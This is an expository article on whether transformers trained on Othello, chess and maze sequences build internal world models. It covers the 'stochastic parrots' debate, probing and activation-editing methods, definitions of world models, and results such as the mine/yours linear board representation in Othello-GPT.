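# World models inside sequence models trained on Othello, chess and mazes

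## The question, the models and the three test domains

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The large language models behind chatbots begin as sequence models of text, where the items are words or pieces of words. Since about 2021, researchers have also trained much smaller networks of the same design on sequences from a single activity, such as playing Othello, playing chess or solving mazes. They use these networks to study what a network learns about the world a sequence describes when it is trained only to predict the next item, which is hard to determine with ordinary text.

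An Othello game can be recorded as a list of squares in the order the players filled them, such as E3, D3, C4. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on millions of these lists. They gave it no rules, no picture of a board and no information about which squares are adjacent. Yet when they gave it the beginning of a game from outside the training data, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, and the list doesn't include that information. So the network has either stored a very large number of regularities about lists of moves, or it keeps track of the board.

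### Predicting the next token

The items of a sequence are its tokens. Othello-GPT, as Li and colleagues named their network, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). At every point in a game the network outputs 60 probabilities. Training compares them with the move that came next in the record and adjusts the network's weights so that this move would have received a higher probability. For a game of moves y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

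−[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This formula has no term for legality or winning. Illegal moves are never the right answer, so any probability that the network puts on them is wasted. For one version of the network, Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves, in which neither side follows a strategy.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind the GPT language models, with about 25 million parameters according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It first replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through eight layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. A mask hides later positions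 so that the network can't copy the token it has to predict. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Both steps add their result to the position's vector instead of replacing it, so each position has one running vector that passes through the whole network, called the residual stream. At the start, it holds little more than the identity of one token. In later layers it can hold facts about the entire game so far, and after the last layer a linear map turns it into scores for the 60 possible moves. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. Anything it has computed about a particular game must be in the activations, because the weights stay the same from game to game.

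### Othello, chess and mazes as text

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the layout that Li and colleagues used, black discs start on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns those enemy discs over. A move that turns over no discs is illegal, and a player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

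Take the three moves E3, D3, C4:

- Black's new disc on E3 and its old one on E5 enclose the white disc on E4, which turns black. White now has a single disc, on D5, and exactly three legal replies: D3, F3 and F5.
- White plays D3. The discs on D3 and D5 enclose D4, which turns white.
- Black plays C4. The discs on C4 and E4 enclose D4, which turns black again.

The vocabulary for Othello games leaves out the central squares, so the record never contains the token D4, even if the disc there has changed colour twice. To find out what stands on D4 after thirty moves, one has to replay the game and apply the rule for turning discs at each move. The vocabulary also has no token for a pass, so working out whose turn it is can require knowing the board position.

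Chess records omit a different part of the state. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), the first study of this kind on chess, wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination. The moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 become the tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, which do not name the pieces. If the game continues b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and the next token is f1, only five tokens can legally follow (e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6), because a white bishop has stood on f1 since the start and e2e4 opened its diagonal. A network that completes such moves correctly, as the study's network did with high accuracy after enough training, has to get this information from the earlier moves and from regularities across many games.

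In the maze experiments, the text describes the whole layout, but lists the connections between cells in random order. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used mazes on grids of up to seven cells by seven, without loops, so that exactly one route joins any two connected cells. Every cell has its own token. The text starts with the list of connections, separated by semicolons, each a pair of neighbouring cells with a passage between them. The origin and the target follow, and then the path, cell by cell. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) used the same scheme, which comes from a software package described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023). To test a trained network, the experimenter supplies everything up to the marker that starts the path and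 lets the network write the rest. The passage that decides the first turn may be anywhere in the list, and the correct first step can depend on a junction many cells away.

Researchers favor these domains because they can compute the true state. A short program can replay an Othello or chess record and report the content of every square, so an experimenter can check a claim about a network's internal board against the real board over thousands of games. Ordinary text doesn't allow a comparable check, because no program can list the facts that a newspaper article presupposes. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of poker-playing sequence models, likewise concludes that the clearest evidence about world models comes from synthetic or structured domains, where the hidden state has an objective definition.

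Games also make it unlikely that a model is relying on rote memory. Othello has an estimated 10⁵⁸ possible games, and the training data contain 20 million. After a dozen moves of a random game, the sequence so far is almost certainly not in the data.

### Surface statistics or a model of the game

A network could therefore produce legal moves in more than one way, and the rival explanations come from a dispute about language models that ran from 2020 to 2022. The sceptical view is that a network learns surface statistics, which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process that generates the sequence. For Othello, the list might include which openings are common, or that corner squares are played late. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces the simplest version of this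 view to the n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows the few words before it. The paper describes, and later rejects, the view that a language model completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" by much the same counting on a far larger scale.

The philosophical case comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents speakers use them to convey, which lie outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argue that no amount of it allows a learner to recover the relation. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when its correspondent asks for help building a weapon against a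 bear, because it has never connected "stick" or "rope" with any object. In a second thought experiment, which is closer to the game studies, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) claimed in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the parrot in the title stands for a system that haphazardly fits together pieces of its training data.

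Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) also treated the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They considered a learner that can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Assertions in programmers' tests, such as one that x equals 3, supply this kind of information. If every expression has one fixed value wherever it is valid, the learner needs only finitely many queries about an expression to build a representation that preserves sameness of value. The task can become impossible if values change with context. They show this with a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The programs check whether some n is smaller than M, and no finite number of checks can distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. Merrill and colleagues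 make no strong claim that the result applies to natural language.

Othello bears on the sceptics' suggestion about mechanism, that good prediction of form comes from correlations in the form alone, but not on their thesis about meaning. Bender and Koller grant that a language model learns a useful reflection of meaning, and a vector that encodes the disc on D4 is no more connected to a physical disc than the octopus is to a rope. The impossibility proof does not apply either, since it needs infinitely many possibilities and Othello has finitely many games. Othello is relevant to the suggestion about mechanism because its records contain indirect evidence about the board, since only moves that fit the board appear in them. Bender and Koller considered similar evidence, the tests that programmers leave in their code, and replied that only a learner equipped by its developer to recognise the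 tests could benefit from them, but nobody equipped Othello-GPT in this way.

The opposing position holds that prediction can lead a network to build a model of the process that produces its data. In 2022 there was little direct evidence for this. Li and colleagues could cite findings that language models represent colours in an arrangement resembling human colour space and weakly encode simple facts about a described situation. Others defended the possibility on general grounds. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) disputed the assumption that text is insufficient material for learning to understand language. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argued that meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, so the question has to be settled by examining those states, not the training objective.

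Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, calls a pair of Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. The conclusions drawn from them extend well beyond Othello. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took the work to support the claim that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), which examines his reasoning, accepts this claim within the domain of the experiment. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further, describing the internal representations of language models as "far richer than their token-level objective requires".

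The claim to test is the last one, that training on a narrow prediction task yields more modelling than the task seems to need, and these networks are small enough to test it on. Finding a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT would not be enough to confirm it. The legal moves follow from the position, so a network that tracks the position may be doing no more than its task demands. If some networks do represent more, we still have to explain why. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that the existing tasks are too complex to show precisely which statistical features of a prediction problem shape what a network represents.

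### Probes and interventions

Legal moves alone cannot decide between the two positions, since both predict them. The experiments therefore turn to the activations, with two tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For Othello, the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer over many games, labels each vector with the true board, and trains one probe per square to classify it as "black", "white" or "empty". The network's weights don't change. The probe is then tested on examples held back from its training, and its accuracy is compared with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can compute more, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models*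 (2026) cautions, it may be working out the board itself from a record of the moves.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. An intervention tests this. The experimenter changes the activations partway through the computation so that the probe's output for E6, say, changes from a white disc to a black one, then lets the remaining layers run. If the network's predictions shift to the moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the input moves are unchanged, the network was using the board information in those activations.

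Kenneth Li, in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), explains the two tools through the analogy of a crow outside a window that calls legal moves in a game it can hear but not see. Probing is like discovering seeds on the windowsill laid out like the current position. In the analogy for intervention, someone rearranges the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

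## What counts as a world model, and what a prediction task needs

A probe that correctly identifies the disc on E6 gives evidence about one square at one layer, and so does an edit that changes the network's next move. Whether such results show that the network has a world model depends on the definition, and researchers have used several.

At its simplest, a world model consists of a set of possible states and a rule that assigns one of them to every input. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, write the set as Φ and the rule as φ, so φ(x) is the state that the sequence x leads to. In Othello, x is a record of moves, and φ(x) is the resulting board together with the player to move. Different records can lead to the same state. For example, C5, E6, F3, E3, F4 and C5, E6, F4, E3, F3 produce the same board with the same player to move, so φ assigns them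 the same state. A task is consistent with the world model if the state alone determines its answers, that is, if there is a function g such that y = g(φ(x)) for every input x. Listing the legal next moves and identifying which player has more discs are both consistent tasks.

This definition describes only the game. To say that a network has the model, one also needs conditions on its activations.

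### Conditions on the network

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take their conditions for representation from philosophical theories. A pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences the network's behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe can test the first condition and an intervention the second. The third is needed because a pattern that stood for whatever caused it could never be wrong. Suppose the disc on E6 is black, but the probe's output is "white" and the network gives a high probability to a move that would be legal only if the disc were white. The network has then misrepresented the board, and this error explains the illegal prediction.

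These conditions apply to single features. A world model also has to preserve the structure of the thing it models. This is the central requirement in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), which gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The world is the living room, and the model is a floor plan showing the robot's position. The plan leaves out many details, such as wall colour, but whatever it keeps has to match the room. Mathematicians call such a simplified copy a homomorphic image.

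To apply this idea to a network, they split the network at some layer. Let α be the process that turns a situation w into the network's input, f₁ the layers before the split, g the probe, and φ₁ the simplification that turns the real situation into the model. The activations contain a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

holds for every situation w, at least approximately. For Othello, the left side means writing down the game, running the first layers on the record and applying the probe. The right side means looking at the real board. Both g and φ₁ have to be simple functions, and g is usually linear. Without this restriction, any activations at all would contain a model of something.

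To exclude trivial cases, a world model counts as learned only if a function as simple as the probe could not extract it directly from the input. In Othello, a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the record, so a linear probe on the raw list of moves can tell full squares from empty ones, and the network has to compute only the colours of the discs.

A world model counts as emergent if a simple function could not compute it from the output either. An internal list of legal moves would not qualify, because the output of a well-trained network is nearly that list. The board does qualify, because many different boards allow the same moves. An emergent world model may still be necessary for the task, since a network may need the board to compute the legal moves.

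Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also distinguish two degrees of use. A world model is causally complete if it determines the network's whole output, so that the decoded board alone would fix all 60 probabilities. It is causal in a weaker sense if it determines some varying aspect of the output. Their example of the weaker sense is a neuron in an earlier network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding it at zero made the network produce negative reviews, and holding it at one made it produce positive reviews, although this value alone doesn't determine the next character. Networks rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, and one that satisfies them approximately may be combining a world model with heuristics, which are local rules that give the right answer only in some situations.

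### Lookup tables, ripples and simulators

Perfect predictions don't require a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table. Beckmann and Queloz compare the sceptical picture of language models to "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which imitates intelligence with an enormous table of inputs and replies. Such tables don't compress their data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern in data as real if it has a description that is more compact than a list of the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn places most real systems somewhere between those that only memorise their data, which achieve no such compression, and those with a compact internal model, which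 achieve a great deal.

A successful probe also isn't enough to show that a network has a world model. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a probe may decode the board from one part of a network's activations while the later layers read only another part. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any network that learns to predict the output of a complex process will have some internal variables that correlate with variables in the process.

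In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, "world model" usually has a stronger meaning. It refers to a model that also predicts how each action changes the state, so it can be run forward without new observations. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a test of this ability. At a chosen moment, the experimenters stopped giving a network true observations, fed its own predictions back as input, and measured how its errors grew.

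Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately don't require a world model to include a rule that turns a board and a move into the next board. A network can represent the current board without such a rule. Othello-GPT can generate a whole game if it receives its own moves as input, but it has the complete record of moves at every step, so it could work out each board from that record without ever updating an earlier one.

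Researchers also disagree about where to look for a world model. Vafa and colleagues argue that a probe may decode several different states from the same activations and can't determine which of them the network relies on. They instead train the network a little further on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state. If the network has the world model, it should give the same answer for two records that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for records that lead to different boards. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what is inside the network, because much of the dispute is about how these systems work and a lookup table could match their accuracy. The two approaches can give different results for the same network, since a representation of the board that guides its next move may still have little effect on how it learns a new task.

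### Four things a task can need

Suppose that a network meets all the conditions. Whether it has modelled more than its task needs is a separate question, and "needs" can refer to four different things:

- The next-token partition groups together the states that allow the same next tokens. Vafa and colleagues put two records x and x′ in the same group exactly when NextTokens(φ(x)) = NextTokens(φ(x′)), where NextTokens(s) is the set of tokens that can legally follow state s.
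- The state that fixes all future tokens separates two records if any continuation, however long, has a different probability after one than after the other.
- The full physical state includes everything on the board, whether or not it affects a later token.
- The state that matters for playing well includes only what a player has to take into account to choose good moves.

The difference between the first two is easiest to see in a toy problem from Vafa and colleagues, in which a walker moves along a line of up to five positions, starting at position 1. The token R moves it one step right, L moves it one step left, and "stay" leaves it where it is. L is illegal at position 1, and R is illegal at position 5. A program generates each 100-token sequence by picking at random from the legal tokens at each step, with equal probabilities. With five positions, more than 10⁴³ such sequences are possible,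 but there are only five states.

| Position | Legal next tokens | Can L, L follow? | Can R, R follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | no | yes |
| 2 | L, stay, R | no | yes |
| 3 | L, stay, R | yes | yes |
| 4 | L, stay, R | yes | no |
| 5 | L, stay | yes | no |

At positions 2, 3 and 4 all three tokens are legal, each with probability one third. A model can therefore predict the next token perfectly by distinguishing only three classes: {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. Predicting two tokens ahead requires splitting the middle class, because two steps to the left are possible from 3 and 4 but not from 2, and two steps to the right are possible from 2 and 3 but not from 4. A summary of the past that determines the probabilities of the whole remaining sequence must therefore distinguish all five positions, so in this problem it captures the full physical state.

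The three classes are also too few for a machine that reads one token at a time and stores only the current class. If the walker is in the middle class and the next token is L, it may move to position 1 or stay in the middle class, and the current class doesn't determine which. The Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory implies that such a machine needs different states for any two histories with different legal continuations.

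A transformer is not limited in this way, because it has access to the whole record at every step and could compute the class from scratch each time. The obvious method still computes the position first, as 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. The walker is at the left end if the counts are equal, and at the right end if there are four more Rs than Ls. This simple method therefore distinguishes five positions, although the output requires only three classes.

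Behaviour alone can't show which of these a network does. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a network that predicts every next token perfectly also gives every complete sequence the right probability. It will generate walks consistent with all five positions even if its activations at each step distinguish only the three classes.

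### Othello boards that share their legal moves

In Othello, the same gap appears after a single move. If Black opens with E3, as in the game described earlier, White can reply D3, F3 or F5. Opening with F4 instead flips the same white disc, on E4, and leaves White the same three replies. But the boards differ, because the first has a black disc on E3 and an empty F4, and the second has the reverse.

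A network that treated these two boards as the same could predict White's reply in random legal play as well as one that distinguished them. But if White plays F3, which turns E4 white again, Black can play C5, D6, F4 or G3 on the first board and C5, D6, E3 or F2 on the second. The network must then distinguish the boards to predict Black's move well. Vafa and colleagues report signs that trained networks do group boards by their legal moves when they learn new tasks.

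Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the immediate next token does not compute it. In Othello, the contents of a square are useless in this sense when they do not affect which moves are legal now. A feature that is useless at one point in a game can become useful a move later.

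Unlike the walker's position, an Othello board contains details that no future token depends on. One example is the colour of a disc whose row, column and diagonals have no empty squares left. A move turns over discs only along lines that start from the new disc, so no later move can turn this disc over or use it to enclose others. Its colour can't affect which later moves are legal, but it still counts in the final score. Once the board is full, no move can follow, so all full boards are equivalent for prediction, regardless of who won.

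### Who is winning

The score in Othello is a hard case for any general claim about what prediction needs. Anyone who can see the full board can work out who is ahead by counting the discs. But if a program picks legal moves at random, no later move depends on who is ahead, and the game record has no token for the result. A perfect predictor of such games therefore never needs to represent who is winning.

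Experts choose among the legal moves by what the moves lead to, so a good predictor of expert games has to estimate which player each move favours. If experts play more cautiously when they are ahead, it also has to take account of who is ahead now. The rules, vocabulary and loss function are the same as for random games, but the change of players changes which information helps to predict the next token.

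Perfect play arguably requires a less rich model of the game than weaker play does. A perfect player only has to make a best move in each position it meets. It can treat two positions alike if the same move is best in both, and it can ignore positions that its own play never allows. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, a perfect player could press it without representing the board at all, however complicated the rest of the game was. A less artificial example is a chess endgame database, which covers every position with only a few pieces. A program that looks up its moves in the database plays those positions perfectly without containing anything that a chess player would recognise as a concept.

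A perfect player of ordinary Othello could ignore some of what is on the board, such as the colour of a disc with no empty square on any of its lines. That colour adds the same amount to the final margin whatever happens next, so it can't change which move secures the largest margin against the best defence. A player who always finds that move will also win whenever a win can be forced. However, a spectator who wants to know who is winning has to count the disc.

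The argument is correct about what a perfect player could leave out, but a trained network may still contain that information. Developers usually stop training long before a network plays perfectly. Even two networks that play perfectly could make identical moves in different ways, one by representing the full board and the other by using heuristics. A player without a table of best moves also has to find them, which can mean tracking parts of the board that turn out not to matter.

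Training a network on a wider range of tasks can require it to represent more of the state. In Othello, a network that only has to list legal moves doesn't need the colour of a disc that no longer affects them, but it does need that colour if it also has to report the final score. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that under certain assumptions a network that learns many tasks will recover the latent variables behind its data, the facts that shape the data without appearing in them. These assumptions include a bias towards functions that are simple in a particular mathematical sense, and the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

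The claim that a network has learned "more than the task needs" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of need is specified. Early in a random Othello game, almost every disc can still affect some later move. A network that represents the whole board then has more information than it needs to predict the next move, but little or no more than it needs to predict the rest of the game.

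## Othello: reading and editing the board inside the network

To find out whether a trained network represents the whole board, Li and colleagues examined two versions of Othello-GPT. Both have eight layers with eight attention heads each, and they differ only in their training games. One was trained on the 20 million random games and the other on about 112,000 championship games. The researchers collected 7,605 championship games from one Othello website and 132,921 from another, and held back a fifth of the total.

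On games outside the training data, the top prediction of the version trained on championship games was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. The rate was 0.01% for the version trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network could have memorised its games. Othello has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. They trained a network on another 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences absent from training. Some positions that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, so some of the test boards may have occurred in the training games. But the network receives only the moves, so to benefit from this overlap it would have to treat two different move sequences as equivalent because they lead to the same board, which is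 already part of having a world model.

### Probing for black and white discs

Li and colleagues then trained probes for black, white and empty squares on the activations after each layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the probes' error rates on held-out examples, in percent:

| Probe | Training games of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
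| Linear | none (random weights) | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | championship | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | random | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | none (random weights) | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear | championship | 12.8 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonlinear | random | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and their error was at least 20% at every layer. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7% for the network trained on random games and to 9.4% for the championship network, but the error stayed near 26% for the untrained network. When the researchers repeated the probing 100 times with different random seeds, the error rates varied by about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

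A probe of the same size could not recover the board from the untrained network's activations, which is evidence against the worry that a nonlinear probe works out the board by itself. Training must therefore have made the board easier to extract. The check isn't conclusive, because random weights may scramble the moves in a way that a small probe can't undo. The researchers then edited the board represented in the trained network's activations to test whether the network uses it.

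### Changing one disc

After the opening move E3, White can reply D3, F3 or F5. Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the black disc on D4 becomes white. On the altered board, White can no longer play D3, because the move would not enclose a black disc, and the legal replies are F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6. A successful edit should therefore shift the network's probabilities from D3 to F2, F4 and F6.

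Legal play can never produce this altered board, because after one move Black always has four discs and White one, and here Black has three and White two. A network that had only memorized which replies tend to follow which moves would have no stored answer for this board.

Li and colleagues made their edits with gradient descent, the same method that adjusts a network's weights in training. Here they kept all the weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead. If x is the vector of activations, p the probe, B′ the altered board and L the cross-entropy loss, each step is

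x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. The step moves the activations in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's output closer to B′. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the record of moves up to a chosen layer.
2. Adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for the chosen square changes.
3. Let the next layer compute. It often undoes part of the edit, because information from before the edit still reaches it.
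4. Repeat the adjustment after this layer and every later one, then read off the probabilities for the next move.

Editing worked best when it started at the fourth layer and so covered five layers. An edit that starts earlier changes activations that don't yet represent the board reliably. An edit that starts at the last layers changes the probe's output as intended, but too little computation remains for the new board to change the predicted moves.

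The researchers tried 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves, then added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Each illegal move counts twice because it displaces a legal one. The average error was 0.12 for reachable boards, or about six wrong moves per hundred edits, and 0.06 for unreachable ones. The network's predictions from before the edit, scored against the same altered boards, had average errors of 2.68 and 2.59.

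This is strong evidence that the later layers use the information that the probe decodes. The most important evidence is the success on unreachable boards, which no training game contained. But each edit changed only one square and altered the set of legal moves by about two squares on average. The test therefore shows that the network responds correctly to a local change in the board, but not that it would respond correctly to a complete rearrangement.

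### Mine and yours

Nonlinear probes could find the board but linear probes hardly could, which was puzzling if the network used the board so directly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's.

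They used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. With the new labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the earliest point they measured and 99.6% accurate near the end of the network. Linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. For comparison, guessing the most frequent content of each square at each stage of the game gives 61.8%.

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when the product m·t is +1. If the activations contain m and t along separate directions, a linear probe computes a sum of the form am + bt + c, and no choice of weights gives this sum the same sign as m·t in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The poor linear results thus came from labeling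 discs by color, and the earlier conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear holds only for those labels.

The mine/yours encoding also suits the task. The rule for a legal move depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, so a network with this encoding can apply the same computation on every turn. With a black/white encoding, it would need a separate computation for each player. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads consistent with this explanation, which at each move attend only to one player's moves.

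A linear probe also makes editing much simpler, because it supplies a direction in the activations for each possible content of each square. To turn an opponent's disc on E6 into one's own, the researchers added a multiple of the "mine" direction for E6 to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + α · p

Here p is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit left an average error of 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction instead, to remove a disc, left an error of 0.02. Without an edit, the errors were about 2.7. These results are easier to interpret than those from gradient descent, which can change activations in complicated ways to satisfy a nonlinear probe. Adding a single fixed direction is much less likely to produce the right moves through side effects.

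The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over. A linear probe detected these discs with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction for one of the turned discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not turned. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, but this edit worked less well than editing the disc directly.

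The network seems to combine the board with other ways of finding legal moves, rather than always working out the board first and deriving the moves from it. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes gave the correct content of all 64 squares with the earliest layer at which the network's final linear map, applied at that layer, gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30 on, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the board filled up. In late positions most of the few empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler cue could be enough. Yet edits to the board in 1,000 late-game positions still worked, with an average error of 0.112, which suggests that the network still uses the board late in the game.

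### Smaller networks and other architectures

These results all come from one set of weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained networks with one to eight layers on more than 20 million random games to see how far the results depend on network size (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. In an eight-layer network, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth on. Probing the first layer gave similar results in a one-layer network and a deep one.

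The researchers chose two possible moves, A and B, from the same position. They ran the network on the game with move B, edited the activations at a single layer to match the board after move A, and checked whether the scores for the next move now resembled those that follow move A. In the eight-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, the probes were close to their highest accuracy but the edit had almost no effect, so it gave little evidence that the network uses the board there.

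Edits also failed in the one-layer networks, but this only partly supports Hazineh and colleagues' conclusion that shallow networks contain the board but don't use it. The probe reads the output of the single layer, and only a linear map to the move scores follows. The layer could have used board information in its feed-forward step, before the edit took effect. The results for a network with four layers and one attention head are clearer, because edits worked there much as they did in the full-sized network. These comparisons use averages over 50 games.

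Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, varied the architecture instead, training seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Some have a separate component for reading the input, and the largest have about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Starting from weights trained on ordinary text often made results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to 3–6%.

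To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard gave pairs of them the same games and fitted a linear map from the final activations of one model to those of the other. After mapping, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models, the games and the fitting method (100% would mean the vectors point in the same direction). Yuan and Søgaard consider this similarity stronger evidence for a world model than the probing studies, since it doesn't depend on labels for the squares.

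Their argument is weak because two models can evidently have very similar activations without an accurate board in either. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, GPT-2 chose an illegal move 26.8% of the time and BART 31.7%, yet their similarity on random games was 93.1%, among the highest in the study. They may share simpler information, such as which squares already hold a disc. The study shows that many architectures can learn to produce legal moves, but it gives less direct evidence about the board than the edits do.

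### What a probe could score without turning any discs

Simpler information can also raise a probe's score. In Othello, a disc usually keeps its original colour for at least a while, so a record of who placed each disc gets much of the board right even if it ignores the rule for turning discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this effect directly, whereas comparison with an untrained network checks for it only indirectly.

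For each square, he recorded whether a player had placed a disc there, which player it was and how many moves ago, along with the stage of the game. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. He then trained classifiers to predict the real board from this information alone, and they got 80% of squares right with black/white labels and 81% with mine/yours labels. He calls this score the floor. Most of it comes from empty squares, since accuracy on occupied squares was only about 65%. Always giving the most common answer would be right on 46% of squares.

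Since the moves fully determine the board, a perfect classifier would reach 100%. What matters is how much of the gap between the floor and 100% a probe closes:

share of the gap = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg applied this measure to new probes on the network trained by Li and colleagues, using 1,000 random games:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
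| Black/white | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, worse than a classifier that ignores the rule for turning discs, so its score gives no evidence that the network has applied that rule. The linear probe for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap, so the activations must contain most of the effect of turning discs in a form that a linear probe can read. In a further test, linear probes received both the placements and the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for mine and yours, but not at all for black and white.

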